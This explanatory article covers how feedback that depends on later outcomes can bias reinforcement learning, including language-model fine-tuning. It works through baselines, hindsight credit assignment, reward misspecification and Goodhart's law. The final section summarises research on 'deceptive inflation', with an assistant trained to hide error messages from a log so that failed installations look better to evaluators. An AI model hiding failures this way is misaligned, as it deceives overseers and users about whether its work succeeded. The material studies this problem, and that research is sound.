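# Reinforcement learning from feedback on future outcomes, and how it can bias a model

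## What does it mean for training feedback to depend on the future?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, some procedure gives the result a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Researchers have applied it to video games, driving and climate control, and since 2019 to language models, the kind of program behind chatbots.

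Training feedback often depends on what happens after the program acts, such as whether a trade made money, whether a forecast came true, or whether a customer who liked the advice on Monday wanted a refund on Friday. This feedback contains facts that the program didn't have when it acted, and that often nobody had. Those facts may do no harm beyond adding noise, but they can also systematically bias what the program learns. Which happens depends largely on where they enter the training process.

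### The basic vocabulary

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the main terms with a thermostat that must hold a room at 70°F. The *state* is the situation in which it acts, here the current temperature. The *action* is to turn the heater on or off. The *reward* is the number it receives afterward, +1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state or, more generally, for assigning a probability to each possible action. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly, but after many rounds the policy settles on heating the room when it is cold. The thermostat does not control how fast the room loses heat, so even in this simple example the policy determines only part of the reward.

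In a task with many steps, the *return* is the sum of rewards from a given moment to the end of the task, usually with later rewards counted for somewhat less. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state the goal of reinforcement learning as finding the policy with the highest *expected* return. The expected return is an average over all the ways the task might go, so it can't be read off a single run.

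For a language model the standard set-up is simpler. The prompt is the state, the complete answer is the action, and one reward covers the whole answer. Nothing comes after it, so return and reward are the same number. (A model that searches the web or runs programs before it answers takes many steps, and the longer version applies again.)

Language models also do not start from random behaviour. They first learn to continue text, from a very large amount of it, and *fine-tuning* is the further training that turns such a model towards a particular task or manner. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is fine-tuning in which the reward comes from people's judgments. In the usual recipe people compare pairs of answers, engineers train a second model (the reward model) to predict which answer people would prefer, and its scores then serve as the reward. Two training algorithms come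 up again and again:

- Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) makes answers more likely when they score better than expected, and limits how far one update can move the model.
- Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the pairs, so that the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

PPO is a *policy-gradient* method. Such methods make an action more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds a reference value, called the *baseline*. A natural baseline is the average reward the policy earns in the same state. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) defines the *advantage* of an action as the expected gain from choosing it instead of an action drawn from the policy.

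In ordinary RLHF, people compare answers right after reading them, before the advice has had any effect. They can only guess how it will turn out.

### What was known, what happened, and what could have happened

Suppose a doctor can choose between two treatments for a patient. Of a hundred patients like this one, 90 would recover on the first treatment and 70 on the second. She prescribes the first, and the patient does not recover. A colleague prescribes the second to a similar patient, who recovers. Anyone who judges the two doctors by these outcomes will rank the colleague higher, even though the colleague chose the worse treatment.

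*Decision-time information*, I, is everything the doctor could observe or know when she prescribed, including the symptoms, test results and recovery rates. The *realised outcome* is what happened to this patient, including the part due to chance, and is represented by the reward R. The *expected outcome*, E[R | I, a], is the average reward over everything that could have followed the prescription, where a is the action of prescribing it. The difference between the realised and expected outcomes is luck, and it averages to zero because the expected outcome is itself an average.

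The comparison of the two doctors is therefore misleading only some of the time. Among many such pairs of patients, only the one on the worse treatment recovers in 7 cases out of 100 (0.1 × 0.7), while only the one on the better treatment recovers in 27 (0.9 × 0.3). With enough patients, the better treatment ranks higher, but with one patient each it may not. Pignatelli and colleagues count this among the basic difficulties of the field, because lucky results are hard to tell from good decisions when feedback is late and noisy.

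"Could observe or know" is ambiguous about information that was available but never obtained, such as the result of a test a doctor could have ordered but didn't. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for a forecasting program that searches a news archive cut off at the date of the forecast. It distinguishes between the best forecast the entire archive would support and the best forecast the retrieved articles would support. A shortfall between the first and the second is poor research, and a shortfall between the second and the probability the program reports is poor judgment. Neither benchmark uses anything published after the forecast date, so the program can be faulted for failing to look something up, but not for missing information that nobody had yet written.

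### Late, random, or unknown to the model

Discussions of outcome feedback tend to run together three properties that can occur separately.

A reward can arrive late without depending on how the future turns out. If a program writes a mathematical proof and the checker takes until the next morning, the proof was still right or wrong when the program finished it. Delay does make it harder to work out which of many earlier actions deserves the credit, but that problem has a large literature of its own and would exist even if nothing happened by chance.

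A reward can depend on chance and still come immediately, as it does on a slot machine. The biological experiments that Bereket and Leskovec use for training are similar. Their model has to give the probability that disturbing a particular gene will have a strong effect on a cell, and the question doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer.

Someone can also compute a reward from information the model lacked, even if the outcome is already settled and the reward comes without delay. Suppose a card player bets on a face-down card that a judge can see. To the player, the card is as uncertain as a coin toss, so if the judge only pays out the bet, the reward behaves like any other chance reward. If the judge instead looks at the card and grades how sensible the bet was, the grade depends on how he uses his extra knowledge, and its average may not match the merit of the bet. He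 might mark down a sound bet because the player missed something the player could not have seen.

The doctor's case had all three properties, which is probably why they are easy to confuse. News of the outcome came weeks later, the patient's recovery depended partly on chance, and a reviewer who knows the outcome knows more than the doctor did at the time.

### A safe option and a gamble

A simple hypothetical choice shows the effect of chance. A program can take a safe option that always gives a reward of 5, or a gamble that gives 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected reward is 10p, so the two options are equal on average at p = 0.5. The gamble is worse at p = 0.4, where its expected reward is 4, and better at p = 0.6, where it is 6.

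Suppose the program tries each option once. At p = 0.4 the gamble is the worse choice, but four times in ten it pays 10 and looks twice as good as the safe option. At p = 0.6 it is the better choice, yet it pays nothing and looks worthless just as often. The two options differ by only 1 on average, while the standard deviation of a single gamble is about 4.9. Repetition helps, but slowly. At p = 0.4 the average of ten gambles still beats the safe option about 17 times in 100, and the average of a hundred gambles does so about 2 times in 100.

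With the same numbers, a single training step can push the policy towards the wrong option. If p = 0.4 and the policy chooses each option half the time, its average reward is 4.5. With that average as the baseline, the safe option has an advantage of +0.5 and the gamble has an advantage of −0.5. But a gamble that happens to win scores 5.5 above the baseline, so a policy-gradient update computed from one winning gamble and one safe choice pushes eleven times as hard towards the gamble.

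Language models can be trained this way on forecasting. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to give the probability of events in the news, using only articles published up to a cutoff date. A separate program with access to later sources established what had happened, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual result. Suppose the evidence available at the cutoff supports a probability of 0.7. A forecast of 0.7 gets a reward of −0.36 if the event occurs and −1.20 if it does not, while an overconfident forecast of 0.9 gets −0.11 or −2.30. The overconfident forecast gets a higher reward whenever the event occurs, but a lower one on average (−0.76 against −0.61).

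In this set-up, an outcome counts as "future" if it came after the cutoff. All the events had already resolved before training began, so the designers had to keep later articles out of the model's view.

### Where later information can enter training

The payout of a gamble or the resolution of a forecast can enter training at several points, and in most real systems it enters at more than one.

1. *The reward itself.* The realised outcome, or a score computed from it, goes into the update as the reward, as with the log score above.
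2. *The baseline or the scale.* The number that training subtracts from the reward, or divides it by, can itself depend on the outcome, and Ye and colleagues show that a divisor of this kind can shift the probabilities a forecaster learns to report.
3. *The selection of examples.* Designers can keep only the attempts that turned out well and train the model to imitate them, which, as Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, point out, hides the occasions when the same actions failed.
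4. *The model's input.* Later facts can reach the model while it is deciding, in a retrieved document or from its own memory, as when someone tells a model that it is September 2008 and it draws on what it has read about the months that followed (the example is from *HindsightBench* (2026)).
5. *A teacher's view.* The model can learn from a teacher that holds privileged information, meaning information available during training but not when the model is in use, which is the arrangement in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026).
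6. *An evaluator's view.* A person or model that grades the decision can see a real or simulated outcome first, and Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, do this on purpose, so that a shopping assistant earns no credit for advice the customer would come to regret.

A realised outcome that enters training only as the reward is harmless on average. Lucky and unlucky results count in proportion to how often they occur, so over many tries training favours the option with the higher expected outcome, even though a single update can favour the wrong one. The other routes don't guarantee this in general, though some are safe under particular conditions, and Liang and colleagues have evidence that an evaluator's hindsight can improve training. But if the designers of the gambling program discard the losing gambles at p = 0.4, the gamble appears to pay 10 every time, and more data of the same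 kind will not correct this error. Such an effect is called *future leakage*, which means that information from after the decision changes what the model learns to do on average, rather than only adding noise.

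## When does rewarding realised outcomes leave learning unbiased?

Over enough patients, the luck in the two doctors' results cancels out. Luck cancels out in policy-gradient training too. Each step in the proof of this rests on an assumption, and later information biases training by breaking one of them.

### Why luck averages out

Let π(a | I) be the probability that the policy takes action a, given decision-time information I. Training tries to raise the policy's average reward J, which is the expected outcome of each action weighted by how often the policy takes it:

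J = Σₐ π(a | I) · E[R | I, a]

The gradient, ∇J, is the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters so that J rises fastest. Adjusting them changes how often the model takes each action. It does not change what tends to follow an action, so only π varies:

∇J = Σₐ ∇π(a | I) · E[R | I, a]

The identity ∇π = π · ∇log π turns this sum into an average over the actions the policy really takes:

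∇J = Σₐ π(a | I) · ∇log π(a | I) · E[R | I, a]

Nobody knows the expected outcome E[R | I, a]. But ∇log π(a | I) depends only on what the model could observe and what it did, so it is already fixed when the future arrives. Multiplying it by the realised reward and averaging over all possible futures therefore gives the same result as multiplying it by the expected outcome:

∇J = E[∇log π(a | I) · R]

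A training program can record everything inside the last average. Ronald Williams published this formula in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, and *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) starts from it. In a task with many steps, training adds up one such term per step, each multiplied by the return from that step onward, because an action cannot affect earlier rewards.

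In the earlier choice between a safe 5 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability p = 0.6, a policy might try both options equally often and have a single parameter, the log-odds of gambling. Then ∇log π is +0.5 for the gamble and −0.5 for the safe option. A winning gamble contributes 0.5 × 10 = +5 to the update, a losing gamble contributes nothing, and a safe choice contributes −0.5 × 5 = −2.5. These happen in 30%, 20% and 50% of tries, so the average update is 0.3 × 5 − 0.5 × 2.5 = +0.25, which equals the exact gradient and favours the gamble. No individual update is close to this average, and half of them point the wrong way, towards the safe option.

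"Unbiased" describes only this average. Individual updates have a variance of about 10.6, so it takes roughly 170 tries for the standard error of their average to fall to 0.25, the size of the signal.

### What the proof takes for granted

The tries must come from the current policy. Suppose p = 0.4, so the safe option is better. The policy now tries both options equally often, but the training data come from when it gambled nine times in ten. With no baseline, the average update over those data is 0.9 × 0.5 × 4 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 5 = +1.55, when the right value is −0.25. The gamble becomes more likely only because the data contain so many gambles. Weighting each try by its current probability divided by its old one corrects this. PPO, which typically reuses a batch of answers for several updates, applies this ratio but limits its effect, which makes training more stable but the correction less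 exact. Training must also use all the tries, not only the successful ones.

The reward has to enter the update linearly, so that the average update depends only on the average reward. If engineers cap all rewards at 8 to stop extreme results from upsetting training, the gamble at p = 0.6 is worth only 4.8. That is less than the safe option, so training will settle on the safe option. Dividing by the standard deviation of a group of rewards, a common step in training language models, also breaks linearity, because the divisor depends on the outcomes. The logarithm in a forecaster's reward doesn't cause this problem, because the designers want to raise the average log score itself.

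The remaining assumption concerns the baseline. Suppose training subtracts a number b(I) that depends only on decision-time information. Its total effect on the average update is

Σₐ π(a | I) · ∇log π(a | I) · b(I) = b(I) · Σₐ ∇π(a | I) = b(I) · ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of the actions add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. Any such baseline cancels, even a badly chosen one. A good one cuts the noise. With the average reward of 5.5 as the baseline, a winning gamble contributes +2.25, a losing one −2.75 and a safe choice +0.25. The average is still +0.25, but the variance falls from 10.6 to 3.0.

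The same algebra applies to a baseline b that varies with what happens later. It changes the average update by −Σₐ ∇π(a | I) · E[b | I, a], so it adds no bias whenever its average is the same for every action the model could choose.

The baseline in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models, narrowly fails this test. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. That average includes the attempt's own reward, so it rises slightly when the attempt does well. This shrinks the average update by a constant factor, to seven-eighths of its size in a group of eight, without changing its direction. Leaving each attempt's reward out of its own baseline removes the shrinkage.

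### Baselines computed with hindsight

Mesnard and colleagues describe Alice, who joins a football game in a new city. She plays badly, but her team wins because her partner Megan is very good. Ordinary training would make everything Alice did more likely. A baseline that depends only on what Alice knew beforehand doesn't help much, because she didn't know how good Megan was and the team seemed to have an even chance. But Megan's skill is clear after the game, and Alice's play did not cause it. If a win is worth +1, a baseline that accounts for Megan's skill is close to 1, so Alice gets almost no credit for the win.

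This is the *counterfactual* estimator. It subtracts the average reward given both the decision-time information and some later fact, which Mesnard and colleagues call Φ. They prove that the update stays unbiased if Φ is independent of the action given the state, and that the resulting advantage is no noisier than the usual one. Because the independence is conditional on the state, a program can gamble more often on days when the odds look good, even though its gambles and its luck are then correlated over a month. The condition only requires that, on a day with given odds, choosing to gamble doesn't change the coin's chance of falling well.

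In the running example, let Φ be how the coin would fall, whether or not the program gambles. If the gamble would win, it pays 10 and the safe option pays 5, so the baseline is 7.5. If the gamble would lose, it pays 0 and the safe option still pays 5, so the baseline is 2.5. At p = 0.6, the gamble is 2.5 above its baseline in 60% of cases and 2.5 below it in the other 40%, so its average advantage is +0.5. The same calculation gives −0.5 for the safe option. Both averages are correct, and the variance of the update is half what it was when the baseline was the plain average.

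Now let Φ be whether a payout of 10 occurred, which only a gamble can produce. When it occurs, the average reward is 10. When it does not, the program either played safe or gambled and lost, and the average reward is 2.5 / 0.7, or about 3.57. A winning gamble therefore has an advantage of 10 − 10 = 0 and a losing one has an advantage of −3.57, so the gamble's average advantage is 0.4 × −3.57 = −1.43. The safe option's average advantage is 5 − 3.57 = +1.43, so training moves towards the safe option even though it is the worse one.

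| Baseline (p = 0.6) | Its average after a gamble | Its average after a safe choice | Average update | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | 10.6 |
| Average reward | 5.5 | 5.5 | +0.25 | 3.0 |
| How the coin would have fallen | 5.5 | 5.5 | +0.25 | 1.5 |
| Whether a payout of 10 occurred | 7.43 | 3.57 | −0.71 | 0.4 |

The last baseline gives the steadiest updates, so an engineer who judged a training run by its smoothness would prefer it, even though the updates move the model in the wrong direction.

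The error also occurs when one option is much better than the other. With this baseline, a winning gamble always scores exactly 0 and a losing one always scores below 0, so the gamble can never have a positive advantage. Even at p = 0.99, where the gamble is worth almost twice as much as the safe option, its advantage is about −0.05 and the safe option's is about +0.05, so learning still favours the safe option, though weakly.

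Telling the two kinds of fact apart in practice requires knowing what the action could have affected. If a program trades shares in small amounts, its baseline can probably include the movement of the whole market. It should not include the value of the program's own portfolio a month later, because the program's trades helped determine that value. Mesnard and colleagues list handmade baselines that engineers have used in this way, such as one for the video game StarCraft II that includes the opponent's private observations. They point out that someone has to know that such information is independent of the action.

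In practice, if the program plays safe, nobody may toss the coin, which leaves no result to put in the baseline. Mesnard and colleagues discuss using a statistical model to fill this gap. After a gamble, the payout shows how the coin fell. After a safe choice, the model generates a coin result that favours the gamble 60% of the time. Either way, the baseline uses a favourable result in 60% of cases, so it stays independent of the action. The guarantee depends on the model being exactly right. If the model used 50% instead, the baseline would average 5.5 after a gamble and 5 after a safe choice, so it would no longer be independent of the action.

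### Correcting for what hindsight gives away

A later fact that depends on the action can still go into the baseline if training corrects for the dependence. Mesnard and colleagues' *future-conditional* estimator multiplies the baseline by

π(a | I) / P(a | I, Φ)

where the bottom term is the probability that the model took action a, judged with knowledge of Φ. If Φ makes an action look more likely than it was beforehand, the correction lowers the baseline for that action. Its effect is to give every action the same average baseline, which is all that unbiasedness needs.

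Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, put the outcome itself into the baseline. Their baseline is Z · π(a | I) / h(a | I, Z), where h(a | I, Z) is the probability that the model took action a given I and the return Z. This baseline depends on both the action and the return, but they prove that it introduces no bias under a condition on the possible returns. Independence is therefore not necessary for an unbiased update, though it is sufficient.

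Suppose a fair coin that pays 10 or nothing replaces the safe 5. Option A now wins 60% of the time and option B, the coin, wins 50% of the time. If the program tries both equally often, A accounts for 0.6 / 1.1, or about 54.5%, of all wins. The baseline after a win with A is 10 × 0.5 / 0.545 = 9.17, so the advantage is +0.83. After a win with B, the baseline is 11 and the advantage is −1. After a loss with either option, the advantage is 0. Over all tries, the advantage averages 0.6 × 0.83 = +0.5 for A and 0.5 × −1 = −0.5 for B, which are the correct values. The variance of the update is about 0.05, compared with 6.1 for an ordinary baseline.

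That improvement depends on knowing the 54.5% figure, which already shows that A is better, since A can only account for more than half the wins if it wins more often. A program has to learn such figures from the same noisy results. If it estimated A's share of wins at 45%, every win with A would count against A, and training would move towards B. Exact hindsight probabilities remove nearly all the noise, but errors in estimating them introduce bias.

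The condition on returns also matters, because the method needs every return that the policy might produce to be possible under each action. The original example violates this condition. There, 10 and 0 can only come from the gamble and 5 only from the safe option, so h is always 1 for the action taken and 0 for the other. At p = 0.6, if the policy gambles with probability q, the method gives the gamble an average advantage of 6(1 − q) and the safe option 5q. These are equal at q = 6/11, so training stops with the program gambling about 55% of the time, when it should gamble every time. *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar counterexample. One option always pays 1 and the other always pays −2, and the policy chooses them two-thirds and one-third of the time. The true advantages are 1 and −2, but the return-based method gives 1/3 and −4/3.

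Mesnard and colleagues' correction has the same limit. It requires P(a | I, Φ) to be above zero for every action the policy might take, but a payout of 10 rules out the safe option. Applying the correction to the payout baseline gives advantages of +0.5 for the gamble and +2.5 for the safe option, so it still favours the wrong choice. Mesnard and colleagues also warn that, even where the correction is valid, the ratio can add enough variance to cancel the benefit.

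### Why researchers use hindsight at all

Ordinary training gives an action credit for everything that happened after it, including events it did not affect. Over a long task, these unrelated events accumulate until they hide the effect of any one decision. The usual remedy is to discount distant rewards, which reduces the noise but also makes the algorithm ignore late consequences. Harutyunyan and colleagues object that discounting uses closeness in time as a substitute for causation. They also point out that an ordinary return updates only the estimate for the action taken, while hindsight probabilities allow one result to update the estimates for other actions too.

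Their own first version estimated how likely an action was given a later *state* of the task. Meulemans and colleagues found that a detailed description of a later state usually reveals what the program did earlier, whether or not those actions affected the reward. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the estimate becomes identical to REINFORCE's and just as noisy.

Their alternative, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), starts with the probability that the action was taken, given a later *reward*. It divides this by the action's ordinary probability and subtracts 1. The result is zero if the action did not change the probability of the reward, and COCOA then leaves that reward out of the action's credit. The hindsight probability is the numerator here, so an action that could not have produced the reward causes no division by zero. With exact probabilities, the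 method is unbiased even when some rewards can come from only one action.

Meulemans and colleagues tested COCOA on a simple track. At the first step, a program can pick up a key, which it needs to open a door at the far end and collect a treasure. In between, it collects apples of varying value, which are unrelated to the key. With 100 steps between key and door, and with exact hindsight probabilities, COCOA learned to pick up the key almost at once. State-based and return-based hindsight did barely better than REINFORCE, the first because of noise and the second because of bias. COCOA still outperformed the other methods across 30 runs in which neural networks had to learn the probabilities. It did worse when one kind of apple was worth the same as the treasure, because the reward alone no longer distinguished the two. A variant that learned to recognise the rewarding object did better.

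Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, showed that the key-and-door task had been a favourable test for COCOA. COCOA applies hindsight only to later rewards and treats the immediate reward as REINFORCE does. This hardly mattered in the key-and-door task, because the step with the key brought no noisy reward. Ramesh and colleagues tried a choice between two options whose rewards average −0.5 and +0.5, with a standard deviation of 5. When the policy chooses both equally often, the true gradient is 0.25. Over 1,000 tries, COCOA's updates averaged 0.20 with a variance of 5.99, while those of a revised method that also applies hindsight to the immediate reward averaged 0.24 with a variance of 0.11. Both methods are unbiased here, but COCOA's variance is more than fifty times as large. These results assume perfect hindsight probabilities.

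In a longer test, only the first of 50 decisions matters. Every later step gives a reward of −0.08 or +0.12 at random, and the last gives 0.02 or −0.02 depending on the first decision. The sum of the random rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.7, about 35 times the size of the reward that matters. In ten runs with learned probabilities, the revised method found the right first action faster than COCOA, and both did better than standard *actor-critic* training, which uses a second network's prediction of the return as its baseline.

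The revised hindsight method did not always perform best. Ramesh and colleagues also built a game in which a paddle has to catch a falling fruit but freezes after a set number of steps, while random rewards arrive throughout. When the paddle froze after four steps and the random rewards were large, actor-critic training failed almost completely and the revised method did well. When the random rewards were small, actor-critic training performed best at nearly every freezing time. It was also clearly better on Lunar Lander, a standard test in which rewards for speed, tilt and leg contact follow closely on each action. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that combining so many factors in the reward makes it hard to work out which action earned it. The hindsight probabilities also depend on the policy, so the program has to keep relearning them as the policy improves.

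### Hindsight for language models

The same long delays occur when language models work in many steps, and in 2026 researchers adapted these ideas to such models. How much of the proof still applies varies a good deal between the adaptations.

The clearest case of unbiased learning comes from teams of models. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) train one model (the Thinker) to write out some reasoning and another (the Solver) to use it to answer a mathematics problem. To judge the Thinker, they also have the Solver answer alone and subtract the reward for that answer from the team's reward. The solo answer doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so subtracting its reward adds no bias. Compared with giving both models the same reward, the method raised accuracy on the MATH500 problem set modestly, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage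 points across four base models. On the AMC23 set, one model gained 10 points and another lost 12.5. The method also used extra computation that the baseline was not given.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, estimate hindsight probabilities by showing the model the successful outcome and asking how likely each of its earlier actions now looks. With a 7-billion-parameter model, their method raised success over GRPO from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text. But the theory requires dividing each hindsight probability by the action's probability beforehand, whereas Tan and colleagues divide by the average hindsight score over the attempt. An obvious action can then get extra credit because the model gives it a high probability with or without the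 outcome. The gains may well be real, but Harutyunyan and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this version.

In *From Outcomes to Actions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) openly accept some bias in Hindsight Policy Optimization. They start from a problem with GRPO, which uses one baseline for a whole attempt. The model's chance of answering correctly rises sharply after a successful search and falls sharply after a failed one, but the baseline stays the same. This mismatch doesn't bias the update, but it grows with the number of steps and can make the update noisier than using no baseline.

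The proposed remedy is to pool similar steps. A separate model embeds each step so that steps with similar meanings lie close together. The method then finds a smooth scoring function that best separates steps in successful attempts from the steps the current policy takes, and adds each step's score to the usual GRPO advantage. Pooling lets the method learn from a search query even if its exact wording has never been tried. It also creates the bias, because two queries that differ only in a date can lie close together even if only one finds the answer.

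Jiang and colleagues compared the method with GRPO and PPO on seven sets of questions that a model answers using a search engine, and on TextCraft, a text game about crafting objects. The question-answering figures are averages over three runs. The "online" version uses successful attempts from the current policy, and the "offline" version uses successful attempts that the initial model produced before training.

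| Average score (%) | PPO | GRPO | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, 3-billion-parameter model | 34.6 | 34.7 | 37.5 | 39.2 |
| Questions, 7-billion-parameter model | 40.5 | 39.5 | 44.1 | 43.9 |
| TextCraft, 3-billion-parameter model | 76 | 81 | 84 | 86 |
| TextCraft, 7-billion-parameter model | 89 | 87 | 93 | 93 |

The offline version also departs from the requirement of fresh samples, because it compares the current policy with the successes of an earlier one. Yet it matched or beat the online version in three of the four comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter model learned almost as well from the step scores alone, without direct reward for the outcome of its new attempts. On these tasks, the reduction in noise evidently outweighed the bias. But the questions have fixed answers, and a good search seldom fails through bad luck, so Jiang and colleagues' results don't show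 how the method would do on something like the gamble, where the better choice often loses.

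## How is leaked future information different from a badly specified reward?

The gambling program whose baseline depended on the payout learned to play safe, even though its reward, the payout, was what its designers wanted it to earn. A program can also learn the wrong behaviour without a leak if its designers reward the wrong thing. The two failures can produce the same behaviour, but designers fix the first by removing the leak and the second by changing the reward.

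### Rewarding the wrong thing

Designers can rarely measure what they want directly, so they reward a *proxy* that stands in for it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define *reward misspecification* as a proxy's failure to preserve the true objective's order of preference. When chance is involved, what matters is how the options rank on average, so a proxy can rank every individual result correctly and still be misspecified. For example, the cap on the gamble's payouts kept a win above the safe option and a loss below it, but reversed the order of the averages.

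*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists three types of error that Pan and colleagues distinguished in 2022. For a model that advises on medical treatment, a *misweighting* error would be to give side effects too little weight relative to recovery. An *ontological* error would be to reward patients' ratings instead of their health. A *scope* error would be to count recovery only in the first week. The scope error concerns time, but it leaves later information out, so it isn't a leak.

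Reward misspecification is closely tied to Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams. Students who know more usually score higher, but if the stakes are high enough, some will cheat, which raises their scores without teaching them anything. In reinforcement learning, the law implies that training on a proxy reward will at first improve the true objective and later damage it. Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small artificial worlds where they knew both the true reward and the proxy, and found it in 19.3% of their experiments.

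Karwowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. Each policy is a point in a many-sided solid, with coordinates that record how often it takes each action in each state, and each reward is a direction. Inside the solid, moving in the proxy's direction also gains true reward if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. At the surface, the policy has to move along a face, and the direction along it that gains the most proxy reward may lose true reward. They prove that stopping training early enough avoids this loss. Early stopping would not help the gambling program, because its payout baseline pushes it in the wrong direction from the first update.

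### A test that separates the two faults

Suppose the medical adviser chooses between the two treatments from the doctor's case, where the better one is a course of injections and the worse one a course of pills. The designers want patients to recover.

If the reward measured exactly what the designers want, with everything else unchanged, and training still favoured the wrong treatment on average, the fault would lie in how training used later information. If instead all feedback used only information available at the time of the decision, and training still favoured the wrong treatment, the reward or the judge would be wrong. Both tests assume that training is otherwise sound. If the adviser goes wrong even with both corrections in place, it has some other problem, such as data from an outdated policy.

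For an example of a leak, suppose the designers reward recovery but compare each patient only with others who were in the same condition three days later. The treatment affects patients' condition on day three, even though the comparison is meant only to account for some patients being sicker than others.

| | Fever gone by day three | Fever persists | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections | 86 of 90 recover | 4 of 10 recover | 90 of 100 recover |
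| Pills | 40 of 40 recover | 30 of 60 recover | 70 of 100 recover |

The pills look better in both fever groups, although they are worse overall. Much of the injections' benefit comes from bringing the fever down, and comparing treatments within each group hides that benefit. If the adviser recommends both treatments equally often, the baseline is about 0.97 for patients without fever and 0.49 for patients with fever. The average advantage is then −0.02 for injections and +0.02 for pills, whereas the correct values are +0.10 and −0.10.

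For an example of misspecification, suppose the reward is the rating that patients give at the end of the consultation. They dislike needles, so they give an average of 4.0 out of 5 when the adviser recommends injections and 4.5 when it recommends pills. The two rewards and the two comparisons give four combinations:

| | Compared with all patients | Compared with patients in the same condition on day three |
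|---|---|---|
| Reward is recovery | No fault: the adviser learns to recommend injections | Leak: it learns to recommend pills |
| Reward is the rating | Misspecification: it learns to recommend pills | Both faults: it learns to recommend pills |

Three of the four advisers make the same wrong recommendation, so their behaviour alone does not identify the fault. Improving the reward, perhaps by adding side effects or survival after a year, would not fix a leak, because the comparison would still leave out whatever the injections achieve by bringing down the fever. If the rating is at fault, hiding the future changes nothing, because patients give their ratings before treatment begins. If both faults are present, neither repair is enough alone.

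More data fixes neither fault, and it can make a model learn the wrong lesson more reliably. With exact baselines, chance results push the leaky adviser towards the injections about one time in five when there are 100 patients on each treatment, but only about one time in 500 when there are 1,000.

Misspecified ratings have caused a similar problem in experiments. When Liang and colleagues trained a shopping assistant on ratings given immediately after the conversation, simulated customers became steadily more satisfied, but the true value of their purchases fell below zero.

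### When the evaluator sees less than the model

An evaluator can also have too little information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of RLHF in which the model sees the full state of its task, but the evaluator sees only part of it, such as a log file, and forms a belief about the rest. When comparing two attempts, the evaluator tends to prefer the one with the higher expected return under that belief.

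Standard RLHF treats these preferences as if the evaluator had seen everything. Lang and colleagues prove that, if each state always produces the same observation, standard RLHF trains the model to maximise J_obs, how good its attempts look to the evaluator on average, instead of J, how good they are on average. Their proof assumes unlimited comparison data, so collecting more comparisons does not fix the problem.

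They call the amount by which an attempt looks better than it is its *overestimation error*, and the amount by which it looks worse its *underestimation error*. If E⁺ and E⁻ are the averages of these errors under a policy, then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

A policy that looks best without being best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so it must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) restates this result as the condition that an inferior policy can look optimal only if the errors in its favour outweigh its loss of true return. Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a policy looks better by raising E⁺, and *overjustification* when it lowers E⁻ while reducing true return, whether or not the model intends either.

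One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can keep error messages out of the log. Suppose, using invented values, that a successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. Installing openly is then worth 0.5 on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth 0. But a log with no message could also mean that the assistant never tried. An evaluator who considers the two explanations equally likely values such a log at −3, compared with −5 for a visible failure. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 1.5 on average, so training favours it. Training would stop favouring it only if the evaluator thought a log with no message was more than five-sixths likely to mean a hidden failure.

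Overjustification happens when the evaluator is too suspicious. If a successful installation normally leaves no message, a distrustful evaluator may assume that the assistant did nothing. Training can then favour a long log that the user doesn't want, because it shows the work was done. Lang and colleagues simulated both examples. In the first, the behaviour changed exactly where the theory predicted, and in the second it did so with four exceptions.

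The same incentives can apply to things the policy doesn't control. In another of their examples, a task starts at random in one of several states, and the evaluator can't always tell which. Training can favour a policy that gives up reward to hide a bad start or reveal a good one.

Missing information causes bias only when the evaluator has a wrong belief about what it can't see. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly about its effects. For example, an evaluator who knew that the assistant hid its errors would read a silent log as a failure and value it at −6.

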